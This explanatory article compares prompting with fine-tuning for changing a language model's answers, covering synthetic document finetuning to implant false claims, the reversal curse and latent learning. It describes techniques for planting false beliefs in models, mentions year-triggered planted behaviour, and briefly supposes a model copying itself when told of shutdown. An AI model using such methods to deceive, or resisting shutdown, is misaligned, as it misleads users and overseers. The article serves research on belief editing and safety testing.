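# Changing a language model's answers by prompting or by fine-tuning

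## Two ways to change what a model says

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one word at a time, picking each word based on how probable it computes each possible next word to be. Its answer depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers set by training, and on its prompt, the text it receives before answering. Changing either one can change the answer. For example, a shop can prompt a customer-service chatbot by putting its returns policy in front of it, or fine-tune the chatbot by training it on ten thousand old conversations. Researchers disagree about how far one method can replace the other, including which carries over better to new questions, which holds up when the answer is challenged, and how small signals in a text, such as a date or a warning that the text is false, affect each.

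One example can illustrate both prompting and fine-tuning. Most American cake recipes use an oven temperature of about 350°F (177°C). Suppose someone wants a model to answer 450°F (232°C) instead. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to study how deeply a false claim can take hold in a model.

### Changing the prompt

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. At each step the model predicts the next token using only the preceding context, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. The model computes p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ), the probability of token xₜ given all the tokens before it, where θ stands for the weights. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and these lists pass through a stack of layers. In every layer, an operation called attention mixes information from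 earlier positions into later ones. The intermediate numbers, called activations, vary with the text, while the weights, which govern the mixing, stay the same.

In a chat product, the prompt usually opens with a system prompt, which the developer writes and the user may never see, followed by the user's messages. Suppose a user asks how hot the oven should be for a sponge cake. With no system prompt, the model gives "350" a high probability because its weights were trained on many recipes. Then the developer adds a sentence to the system prompt saying that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. When the model reaches the number in its reply, attention can draw on the "450" a few dozen tokens earlier, in a sentence on the same subject, and "450" may become more probable than "350". If the developer deletes the sentence, the probabilities return to exactly what they were, because the weights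 never changed.

The crudest prompt is a single sentence. For each false claim, Slocum and colleagues wrote a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. They then had Anthropic's model Claude write 20 system prompts, each as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best. In the full cake claim, professional bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract, and put olive oil, vinegar and boiling water in the batter. The detail is there partly because a false claim on its own leaves related questions unanswered, such as whether a year would still be the same length if gravity fell off with the cube of distance, and a universe context can answer them.

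In-context learning is the broader term for using information or examples in the prompt without changing the weights. The survey *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) suggests that a few examples in a prompt probably draw out what the model already learned in its initial training and teach it little that is new. That explanation fits a prompt with three sample translations better than it fits the cake prompt, because the model did not learn the 450°F figure in its earlier training.

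### Changing the weights

A model gets most of its weights' values from pre-training on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already gone through this, and the kind that matters most here follows the same rule. The training program takes a text and looks up, at each position, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. From these it computes the loss:

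loss = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

If the model gives "450" a probability of 2% after the words "preheat the oven to", that token adds about 3.9 to the loss. At 50%, it would add about 0.7. The program works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch of text.

For the cake claim, researchers have another model write thousands of documents, such as textbook pages and news articles, that give 450°F as the usual temperature for baking cakes. They then fine-tune the model on these documents, a method they call synthetic document finetuning (SDF). Afterwards, the user asks about the sponge cake with an empty system prompt. The text before the reply doesn't contain "450", so if the model gives that number, it came from the changed weights. Researchers can also train the model on chats. In one sample from Slocum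 and colleagues, a user planning a course for apprentice chefs asks for recommended reading, and the reply treats 450°F as "an established technical protocol".

Loss masking leaves some tokens of a training text out of the sum above. A masked token stays in the context and influences later predictions, but the model is not trained to produce it. Developers who fine-tune on chats normally mask the user's side. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, print one training example token by token. The masked tokens, 0 to 44, form a system prompt with a tag containing the false statement that the Juno mission found Jupiter's Great Red Spot gone in December 2026. Tokens 45 to 231, which all count toward the loss, are a short article lamenting the storm's disappearance. Training on this example makes such an article more probable after such a tag, but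 does not train the model to write the tag itself. Slocum and colleagues put a short fixed marker in front of each document and mask only that, so that the model learns the claim without bringing up cakes in unrelated conversations.

Fine-tuning can alter every weight, but much of this research uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains far fewer numbers. The weights of a layer form large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA keeps a matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with W + BA (usually with a scaling factor on BA), and training changes only B and A. A square matrix with 8,192 rows holds about 67 million numbers. At rank 64, the setting that Slocum and colleagues normally use, B and A together hold about one million. The addition, known as an adapter, can be stored in a separate file and removed later, or merged permanently into W. *A Model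 Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a study of models that recognise a test without saying so, describes merging a rank-64 adapter, trained on synthetic documents, into the model.

### Repeating, playing along and treating as known

After successful prompting or fine-tuning, a model that answers "450°F" may only be repeating a number from the prompt or the training documents because the question closely resembles the source. The same model may well set the cake program to 350°F when asked to write the control software for a smart oven.

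A model that is only playing along with the claim would also put 450°F in the oven program, but it would drop the claim when someone asked for the truth. Prompts can lead to this because nothing in their format separates a statement offered as information from one offered as a premise. For example, a system prompt may say that the model is a pirate simply to set up a role-play. The Alignment Forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* reports that models sometimes take a flat statement of an implausible fact as an instruction to role-play. Slocum and colleagues made that instruction explicit in one comparison prompt, which begins "Pretend that the following false fact is true".

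A model that treats the claim as known handles it the way it handles the boiling point of water. It uses 450°F even when nobody has raised the subject, gives the figure as its own knowledge, and does not give it up at the first objection. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues ask the model, among other questions, to estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. The question mentions no temperature, but a sensible estimate depends on how long ovens last, which depends partly on how hot they run.

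Telling these apart depends mostly on how one scores the answers, and the scoring rules differ. For practical tasks, Slocum and colleagues instruct the grading model to look for specific details that the task did not supply, and to choose "ambiguous" when in doubt. In their rules for estimates, a reply that discusses the energy use of commercial ovens without naming a temperature counts for neither side. Sutradhar and Roger mark an answer as a failure if it credits the prompt for the fact, even in the reasoning the model writes before replying. Their rule catches a model that openly repeats the prompt, but it would miss one that plays along without saying so.

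"Treating as known" describes behaviour, and "belief" mostly does too in this literature. Sutradhar and Roger explicitly define believing a fact as behaving as if one believed it. The Alignment Forum post expresses doubt that language models have crisp beliefs at all, and describes them instead as having a collection of tendencies that resemble belief.

### Dates and labels

The same claim can affect a model's answers differently depending on the text around it. A cue is a feature of a text that may change how the model uses the rest of the text. Cue sensitivity is how much the model's answers change when only the cue changes.

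The clearest example is a date stated in the prompt. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains no events. For Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta, that is December 2023. A model that takes its cutoff for the present would say that someone born in March 2000 is 23. If the system prompt gives the date as 5 December 2026, the right answer is 26. The date should also affect answers that need no arithmetic. When asked who the American president is, the model should allow for an election held after its cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) adds that a mistaken idea of the date can lead a model to refuse reasonable requests, and that an attacker can plant harmful behaviour that a particular year triggers.

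The cutoff also affects how much of the training data contradicts a false claim. Slocum and colleagues include the claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, in January 2025. Data that ends before then contains no reports contradicting this, but it does contain many recipes that contradict the cake claim.

A paragraph about baking at 450°F could have a label above it reading "the following is false". If both are in the prompt, the model has the label in its context while it answers, and the sensible reply is 350°F. In fine-tuning, the model trains on a document that opens with the label, but the user's question arrives later without one. During training, the token "450" counts towards the loss just as it would without the label. The weights might come to encode that cakes bake at 450°F, or only that documents with such a label say so.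 Both would lower the loss, and the loss formula does not determine which one training produces.

### Three positions, and why the choice matters

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) argue that a model often generalises more flexibly from data in its prompt than from fine-tuning on the same data. For example, a model may be better at using "B's mother is A" to answer "Who is A's son?" when the statement is in its prompt. Slocum and colleagues hold that prompting makes a shallow change, and that of the methods they compare, only training on synthetic documents gets a model to treat a false claim much like genuine knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger propose that a single round of fine-tuning can teach a model to treat any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt as something it already knows.

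The findings of Lampinen and colleagues and of Slocum and colleagues conflict less than they first appear to. Much of the data in *On the generalization of language models* consists of invented words, so that the model has no earlier knowledge of the subject, and the tests require it to infer what follows from the data. *Believe It or Not* mostly concerns claims that contradict what the model has learned, and many of its tests require the model to judge whether the claim holds up. Prompting could work better than fine-tuning for reasoning from a new fact but worse for overriding an old one.

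The choice often depends on money and time. A prompt takes effect at once and stops working when someone deletes it, but the model has to process it again in every conversation, and the space for it is limited. When Lampinen and colleagues put whole datasets into the prompt, they cut the largest ones to an eighth of their size. Fine-tuning costs more at the start. Slocum and colleagues train on 40,000 documents for each claim, about 20 million tokens, and estimate that writing them costs roughly $80 with Claude Haiku 3.5 or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano, before the cost of training. The result, including any mistakes, then lasts through every later conversation with no text in the prompt. Only those who control the model can undo it, by restoring the old weights or detaching the adapter. Users of a closed model also depend on what its owner permits. Slocum and colleagues found no way to train OpenAI's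 GPT-4.1 on plain documents, so they wrote chats instead.

Safety researchers implant claims in models to make them mistake a test for real use, to set traps that draw out bad behaviour, or to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible errors. The claims need not be false. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trains models on synthetic documents about their own specification, the text that sets out how they should behave. A safety test may mislead researchers, though, if the model is only playing along with a claim. If a prompt announces that the model will now be shut down, and the model tries to copy itself elsewhere, the researcher needs to know whether it was acting on the threat or continuing a story the prompt had begun.

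## The case that information in the prompt generalises better

Most facts imply others. If Plato taught Aristotle, then Aristotle's teacher was Plato, and whatever holds for all of Plato's pupils holds for Aristotle too. Documents rarely state these consequences explicitly. The strongest form of the argument for prompting is that a model can usually infer them from a text in its prompt, but often fails to do so after training on the same text. Fine-tuning makes the documents' own statements more probable, in roughly the order and form in which they appear, but may not enable the model to infer what follows from them.

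### The reversal failure

The clearest example is a model that learns a relation in only one direction. A model trained on "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may learn to say who Tereshkova was but fail to name the first woman in space. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *The Reversal Curse* by fine-tuning GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on short statements about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", each in 30 different wordings. The name always came before the description for some people and always after it for others. When the description came first in training, the largest model gave the right name for 96.7% of the questions that supplied the description, but the right description for only 0.1% of those that supplied the name. When the name came first, it scored 50.0% in the trained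 direction and 0.0% in reverse.

A model could score zero even if training had made the correct name more probable, but not the most probable. Berglund and colleagues checked for this and found that GPT-3 gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data. Changing the model size or training settings didn't help, nor did adding other facts to the training data in both orders.

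The loss formula makes this less surprising. A sentence that starts with Barrington's name trains the model to produce the film after the name. Answering the reversed question depends on the probability of the name after the film, which the loss for that sentence doesn't include. A change to the weights might raise both probabilities, but training doesn't require it. Order matters much less in a prompt, because attention can draw on the whole earlier sentence when the model answers, including the name before the film.

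Berglund and colleagues also found signs of the failure in facts from pre-training. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name him as her son. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurs in the training data, and the company may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals.

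### A comparison on matched data

*The Reversal Curse* mentions only briefly that the failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues made the comparison between fine-tuning and prompting their main experiment. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on a set of documents or put all of the same documents in the prompt before the question.

Such a comparison shows little if the model already knows the answers. The largest dataset therefore takes a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, with their properties, and replaces every noun, verb and adjective with a nonsense word. Dogs become "gruds", mammals become "abmes" and warm-blooded becomes "rony". The facts are still related to each other as real ones are, but the model can't have learned them in pre-training. Each fact that the test depends on appears at least once across about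 2,200 short documents, written loosely in the style of an encyclopedia. The wrong answers are hard to spot because they use words that correctly describe other categories. If the right answer is "gruds are rony", a wrong one may be "gruds are zept", where "zept" is true of some other category.

Each of the smaller datasets tests one kind of inference. One contains a hundred comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model must choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and its opposite. Another consists of syllogisms, and a third reuses Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. In every test, the researchers compute the probability the model gives each candidate answer and take the most probable one as its choice, so the model writes out no reasoning under either method. The last column of the table refers to the researchers' proposed remedy, which is to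 add inferences to the training data before fine-tuning.

| Test | Fine-tuning alone | Training set in the prompt | Fine-tuning with added inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed celebrity facts | Near zero | Near ceiling | About as high as the prompt |
| Reversed nonsense comparisons | Lowest of the three | Noticeably better | Better still |
| Nonsense syllogisms | Somewhat above chance | Much better | Better still overall |
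| Reversals and syllogisms in the large dataset | Above chance on reversals | Better | In many cases better than the prompt |
| Categories with only one known fact | Poor | Hardly any better | Still poor |

The near-zero score on celebrities is worse than guessing. The model had four names to choose from, and before any training it scored near chance. The training data also included other celebrities whose descriptions came before their names, and the fine-tuned model always gave those names the higher probability, whatever the question. Fine-tuning taught the model nothing usable about the reversed facts, and it also taught the model which names tend to follow a description, which pushed the score below chance.

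The reversal failure has one important exception. In the large dataset, fine-tuning alone did carry over to some reversed facts, though putting the information in the prompt still worked better. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts can help the model make the reversal. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may never have seen "eagles are a type of bird", but if it has also seen that eagles have wings, it can get from eagles to birds by association. Fine-tuning fails most completely on isolated facts, and few of the facts that people want to teach a model are as isolated as the name of an invented film director.

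Prompting also had weaknesses in these experiments. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the prompted model's score fell considerably. With a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, prompting did worse than plain fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. The results all come from one family of models, although other researchers have observed the reversal failure in several families.

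### One syllogism through both methods

One of the 69 training examples in the syllogism dataset introduces the relationships between glon, troff and yomp, then gives the premises "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". The test question is only about yomp and troff. The six candidate answers combine "all", "some" or "no" with each of the two directions, and the correct one is "All troff are yomp".

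When the training set is in the prompt, the model processes both premises along with the question. Suppose it is scoring the correct candidate, "All troff are yomp", and has reached "All troff are". Attention can connect "troff" with the earlier statement that all troff are glon, and "glon" with the statement that all glon are yomp. The model can then use both statements to compute the probability of "yomp", even though the question never mentions glon.

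After fine-tuning, the premises are no longer in the prompt. Training has made "glon" more probable after "All troff are", and "yomp" more probable after "All glon are". It has not directly raised the probability of "yomp" after "All troff are", because the sentence "All troff are yomp" was not in the training data. To score the right candidate highest, the model would have to recover one premise from its weights, use it to recover the other and combine the two, all while computing a single token.

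Fine-tuned models still score somewhat above chance on this test, which Lampinen and colleagues suspect is due to word association. Training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may make "All X include Z" more probable just because the words often appear in similar places. Association gives the right answer in that case, but it would give the same answer if the premise were "some glon are yomp", from which nothing follows about troff. Association is misleading in this way for most forms of syllogism.

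### Why training might leave implications out

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) argues from these failures that neural networks, when they learn by changing their weights, mostly fail to learn things that are of no use at the time but could be useful later. The title comes from old experiments in which rats explored a maze while neither hungry nor thirsty, and ignored the food and water in it. When the same rats later returned hungry, they ran straight to the food, which showed that they had learned where it was before they needed it.

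In this argument, a training example consists of an input x, a task cue t and the correct output f(x, t). For example, if x is "Plato taught Aristotle" and t is "Who did Plato teach?", the output is "Aristotle". The same x also answers a different question, t′, "Who taught Aristotle?". The model may be able to answer t′ when x is in its prompt, and may have been trained on similar questions about other texts. But according to the argument, training on x with t will not in general store the answer to t′ in a form the model can use when x is not in the prompt.

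If this is right, putting information in the prompt should have a large advantage over fine-tuning on questions that the training data answers only by implication, but no particular advantage on questions that match the form of that data. Fine-tuning may still generalise in other ways. *Latent learning* stresses that training is good at finding what many examples have in common and applying it to new inputs.

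The paper's solution is to store the original texts and bring the one relevant to a question back into the prompt, much as a person recalls an episode. The models generalised better on many of these tests when they had an "oracle", a retrieval system that supplies relevant past examples by design. A working system would have to find the right text itself. With retrieval, nobody needs to guess in advance which questions will come up.

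### Training on inferences drawn in the prompt

The remedy in the table's last column requires some guessing in advance. Before training, Lampinen and colleagues have the model draw inferences from text in its prompt, then add these to the training data. One version gives the model a single sentence and asks for rephrasings and reversals. From "trillips are taller than zax", for example, it should produce "zax are shorter than trillips". The other version puts the whole training set in the prompt and asks for everything that follows from one document in light of the rest. For the syllogism above, this could produce "All troff are yomp". Fine-tuning on that sentence trains the model on the correct test answer, so the weights only have to store a conclusion that the model already reached in context.

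Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues had earlier used a more mechanical fix in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024). They trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This helps with reversals, but it can't produce the conclusion of a syllogism.

*New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) applies a similar idea to 75 invented but plausible news items on mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and events, with five questions on each. In one item, mathematicians have defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and to answer one of the questions a model must compute the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Models from the Qwen 2.5 family with 3 billion parameters or more answered well with the item in the prompt and poorly after fine-tuning on the item alone. The smallest models struggled either way.

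In Self-QA, the method that worked best, the model first writes questions about a news item, then answers them in a separate conversation with the item in the prompt. Fine-tuning uses the questions and answers without the item, so the method is a simple one related to context distillation. In mathematics and coding, the larger models trained this way scored nearly as well as they did with the item in the prompt. Training on paraphrases of the item helped much less, so the training data has to include some of the item's consequences as well as restatements of it.

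In both methods, the reasoning happens when the data is prepared instead of when the question is asked, but the methods differ in how closely the new data can match the test. Lampinen and colleagues prompt a model for reversals and logical consequences, which their tests measure, whereas the questions a Qwen model writes about a news item have to cover whatever a user might want to know. This may be one reason why fine-tuning with added inferences often scored higher than prompting in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments but only approached it in *New News*. Another possible reason is that nonsense words lower the scores for prompting, while fine-tuning may make the same words more familiar to the model.

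The arrangement of the training data mattered a great deal. When Park and colleagues left the news item in each training conversation, ahead of the question and answer, the model learned almost nothing. The item already makes the answer highly probable, so the answer adds little to the loss and barely changes the weights. They call this contextual shadowing. Lampinen and colleagues saw something similar when several versions of a fact appeared in one document, and got better results by splitting the document into separate sentences. Textbooks usually define a term and then use it, so training on whole chapters may run into the same problem.

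*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) found a more basic limit to added inferences, which taught the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash more conclusions without making it better at drawing its own. The researchers fine-tuned the model on two sets of facts and added inferences for only one. On the other set, it did no better than a model fine-tuned without added inferences.

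Their alternative is to train the model to reason at length before it answers, first on a stronger model's worked examples and then with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Reasoning lets the model write down facts it remembers, which puts them in its context. On syllogisms, it did about as well as a model with the whole training set in its prompt, and the skill carried over to the facts it had not practised reasoning about.

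Reversals remained hard when the model had no other way to reach the answer. Given a description, it couldn't recall the matching name directly, so it proposed names and checked whether each fit. This worked better than answering without reasoning, but the checks were unreliable and the scores stayed well below those of prompting. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore narrow the original claim. A fine-tuned model can combine facts it can recall if it has room to write them down, but when it has to reverse an isolated fact, it still does much better with the text in its prompt.

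### Studies that find fine-tuning as good or better

Some studies of the same two methods have found the opposite, or no difference. Before 2023, several comparisons had favoured prompting on unfamiliar data, but they often compared a very large prompted model with a small fine-tuned one, such as GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and a model with 350 million. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, compared the two methods on models of the same size. They used seven sizes of Meta's OPT model, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and gave both methods the same number of examples, usually 16.

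One task was to judge whether a sentence follows from another. The harder, out-of-domain test used sentence pairs built to mislead models that rely on shared words. For example, "the lawyer was praised by the judge" shares its words with "the lawyer praised the judge" but does not imply it. Fine-tuned models of 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, trained on a dataset called RTE, beat prompted models of the same size on this test by 12 and 11 percentage points. At 30 billion, the two methods were within 2 points of each other.

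This refutes the idea that fine-tuning inevitably teaches shortcuts. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning generalises better, because many of the prompted models had barely learned the task. For two of the three training datasets, most of them scored about as well on the harder test as they would have by always giving the more common answer. OPT's context window also held only 2,048 tokens, far too few for the datasets that Lampinen and colleagues put in a prompt.

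In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) used artificial languages to make a stricter comparison. A small grammar generates strings of digits, for example by replacing a symbol with either "3 1" or "1 2 3", and the model sees sample strings with no instructions. It has learned the language if it gives valid strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. The researchers compared the two kinds of string within each method because the raw losses of fine-tuned and prompted models aren't comparable. They gave both methods the same strings and used the best setting for each. Some earlier studies had put fine-tuning at a disadvantage by training too little, including one that went through the data only once.

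Across 18 models of up to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning usually beat prompting on the language the examples came from. With enough examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99 at separating valid from invalid strings, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, average scores ranged from 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral families to 0.59 for Llama 3. When the researchers tested the models on languages with altered grammar rules, the two methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the language closest to the original.

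The unequal conditions that Ghosh and colleagues criticise in earlier studies don't explain the reversal failure. Lampinen and colleagues also compare candidate answers under one method at a time, and they use the same data for prompting and fine-tuning. Too little training can't be the reason either, because GPT-3 answers 96.7% of questions correctly in the trained direction.

The results differ mainly because the studies test different kinds of learning. A grammar is a pattern spread over hundreds of strings, and judging whether one sentence follows from another is a skill that the examples only illustrate. Training is good at pooling many examples, as *Latent learning* acknowledges, but a statement about one film director gives it nothing to pool. Lampinen and colleagues saw the same contrast in a side experiment, where the model had to learn invented rules for rewriting mathematical expressions.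 Prompting did better with few examples, but only fine-tuning kept improving as the number grew.

"Out of distribution" also means different things in these studies. Reversed facts follow logically from the training data, but strings from an altered grammar do not follow from the original strings, so a tie on the grammar test does not show which method is better at finding implications. Ghosh and colleagues found that prompting does worst when the strings use tokens that were rare in pre-training, which fits the drop that Lampinen and colleagues saw with nonsense names. Prompting may therefore have a larger advantage for facts in ordinary words than the nonsense datasets suggest.

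Prompting and fine-tuning can produce equal accuracy even when the model has learned different things. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, had Llama 3 8B sort pairs of numbers below 100 into two classes, "Baz" and "Rud", divided by a straight line. Both methods reached similar accuracy when given the same examples in the same order. The prompted model tended to use patterns from pre-training, such as comparing which number is larger. When the examples in the prompt strictly alternated between the classes, it put every new pair in the same class, whatever the numbers were.

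The activations differed more. By the middle layers of the fine-tuned model, they had collapsed into two clusters, one for each label, while in the prompted model they still reflected the particular numbers. A fine-tuned model that keeps only what the label requires would have little information for answering a different question about the same input, as one would expect from *Latent learning*. Confavreux and colleagues caution that they have shown correlation, not causation, and the collapse was milder with LoRA.

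### The form of the training data

Some of the weakness of fine-tuning comes from the kind of text that researchers train on. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about events after its knowledge cutoff, and it answered 11% of questions about them correctly. They also fine-tuned copies of the model to write in ten different tones, such as sarcastic or formal, and another model matched 96.3% of the responses to the right tone. Zhao and colleagues point out that the two experiments differ in how much there is to learn, whether it involves numbers, and whether the test looks like the training data. These differences may help explain the gap in results, which is usually explained by saying that fine-tuning can teach style but not knowledge.

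In about 4,000 further experiments, they varied these factors separately while keeping the amount of text per fact roughly constant. Encyclopedia-style articles were among the worst training material, and questions with answers were among the best. A model trained on questions and answers did better than one trained on articles even at filling in a gap in an article. Numbers were harder to learn than other facts, and accuracy fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000. It made little difference whether a fact concerned the real world or a character the model was to play.

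Part of the gap in other studies may therefore come from training on prose and testing with questions. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) supports this for questions that require several facts at once. Further training on plain text barely improved accuracy, whereas fine-tuning on questions and answers gave the best results, ahead of looking up documents and adding them to the prompt. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) similarly distinguishes storing a fact from being able to produce it on request, and shows that changing the context during fine-tuning changes how the model later retrieves the fact.

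Format does not explain everything, however. Berglund and colleagues also trained models on instructions to give a certain answer to a certain question, varying only the order in which the question and answer appeared. The models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time when the question came first, but less than 7% of the time when the answer came first.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar limit in reasoning. In one of their invented facts, a diplomat named Brenton Browder met 107 Australian parliamentarians during a term in office. A model can learn to state that number when asked for it but still not use it when asked how many such meetings a new diplomat should aim for. Models scored low on questions of this kind even after training on similar examples. The questions themselves were not too hard, because the researchers kept only those that the model answered correctly five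 times out of five with the information in its prompt.

These experiments used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens of training data, and Zhao and colleagues expect different trends with much more. Synthetic document finetuning uses at least 200 times as much for a single claim, in documents that discuss the claim from many angles and describe many of its consequences. Training at that scale can also change the model's answers to related questions, and Slocum and colleagues report that a trained claim can hold up under challenge far better than a prompted one.

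## The case that only training changes what a model holds true

A model can reason well from a claim in its prompt and still drop it at the first objection. When a prompt says that cakes should be baked at 450°F, the model's weights still encode the 350°F of real recipes, so the model may return to that figure when the user tells it to rely on its own knowledge. A model fine-tuned on documents that give 450°F may repeat that figure when asked the same thing, and support it with reasons and invented authorities.

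Part of this argument is true by definition, because a prompt cannot alter what the weights encode, but the rest needs experiments. Training might replace the old answer or store the new one beside it, so that the model gives one or the other depending on how someone asks. Wang, Griffin and colleagues tested which of these happens, mainly in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025). Slocum and colleagues then tried more claims, harder challenges and stronger prompts.

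### Writing the documents

Most of the work in synthetic document finetuning goes into the documents, which have to outweigh whatever the model read in pre-training. Wang and colleagues begin with a universe context, which describes a world where the false claim is true, and a matching description of the real world for later testing. A language model condenses the false description into a list of key facts, such as the 450°F oven and the frozen butter. For each fact, it lists kinds of document that might naturally mention it, such as textbooks and news articles. It then generates several specific ideas for each kind and writes several documents for each idea. Finally, it criticises and rewrites every draft, removing placeholders such as "[Name Here]" and any sentence that gives away the true fact.

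Rewriting the drafts at first seemed decisive, because models accepted some claims only when the drafts had been rewritten. In June 2025, Wang and colleagues added a correction explaining that, because of a bug, the model writing the drafts had never received the universe context. Some drafts therefore contradicted that context, and the rewriting was fixing those contradictions. With the bug fixed, rewriting helps only modestly.

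The bug did help show which qualities of a document matter. Slocum and colleagues had Claude revise a set of poor documents, which were full of inconsistencies and vague about the claim, with a different aim each time. Making the documents agree with the universe context and making them state the claim more directly both helped a great deal, while making them more realistic helped much less.

In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues use 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each for every claim. They mix these with 40,000 ordinary web pages, which help keep the model from raising the claim in unrelated conversations. They then use a LoRA adapter to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available Meta model with 70 billion parameters, on the mixture. They train a separate copy of the model for each claim, so the results apply to models trained on one false claim, not several connected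 ones.

Training on synthetic documents seems to work about as well as training on real ones, at least when the model has nothing to unlearn. Wang and colleagues collected real news articles about events after a model's knowledge cutoff and trained the model on either those or the same number of tokens of synthetic documents. The synthetic documents did about as well, and sometimes better.

### Claims of different plausibility

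Slocum and colleagues sort their 24 false claims into four classes by how hard they think each will be to implant, because some contradict more of the model's earlier knowledge than others do.

| Class | Claims | Example | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing that contradicts the claim |
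| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 | Reports of the real event |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with the claim on closer inspection |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science, history or everyday knowledge |

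The first class is the least informative. The researchers chose newsworthy events, which tend to be surprising, and the false version is often that the event never happened. The unmodified model already assigns that version a high probability, so it can score high without any prompt or training. The list of false events also includes the attacks on two Minnesota legislators in June 2025, which did take place. The other three classes are a better test of whether training can change what a model holds true, because their claims contradict something in the weights.

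### From a plain prompt to a strong one

Wang and colleagues used four measures to compare SDF with pasting the universe context into the system prompt. Two are multiple-choice tests, only one of which always offers the true answer alongside the false one. The third is an open question, which another model grades. In the fourth, which Slocum and colleagues call Context Comparison, the model reads full descriptions of the false world and the real one and has to reason about which is more likely. This is the hardest of the four because the model can read the true description.

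The pasted prompt did at least as well as SDF on the plausible claims, but much worse on the egregious ones. On this evidence, most users who want a model to accept an ordinary new fact would have no reason to train it. The case for training depends on how well it works for claims that the model resists and under challenges that these measures mostly leave out.

Slocum and colleagues compared training with stronger forms of prompting. They chose the one of Claude's 20 system prompts that scored best on the side-by-side comparison, the hardest of the earlier measures. They also tried many-shot prompting, which fills the context with examples of the desired behaviour. Their version adds 20 questions and answers after the universe context. Eight of the answers are about the claim and treat it as true, and the other twelve answer unrelated questions truthfully.

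It is unclear how much the examples helped. According to a figure caption, they raised the scores, though not to the level of SDF. In the text, many-shot prompting ranks below the best of the 20 prompts and above the pasted universe context. These accounts agree only if the rise in the caption is relative to the pasted universe context. Many-shot prompting scored below SDF in both accounts, and according to the caption, the gap was largest on egregious claims.

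Slocum and colleagues also tested mechanistic editing, which changes the weights without training on documents. The method finds where the network links a subject to a fact and rewrites that link. For example, an edit might change the temperature in "the optimal temperature for baking cakes is 350°F" to 450°F. The researchers split each universe context into single-sentence edits and applied them with a recent method, AlphaEdit. The edited models often picked up one aspect of a claim but failed to connect it to the rest. Writing many more versions of each edit did not consistently improve the results. Changing the weights is therefore not enough on its own, and the position is better stated as a claim about training on many consistent documents.

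### Tasks that never mention the claim

Prompting compares well with fine-tuning when the model only has to use a claim. One of the subtle claims is that traders unconsciously place orders at price levels related to the Fibonacci sequence, which a fictional Dr Elena Marconi supposedly discovered in 2018. Slocum and colleagues print the replies of a fine-tuned model, a prompted model and a mechanistically edited model to the same three requests.

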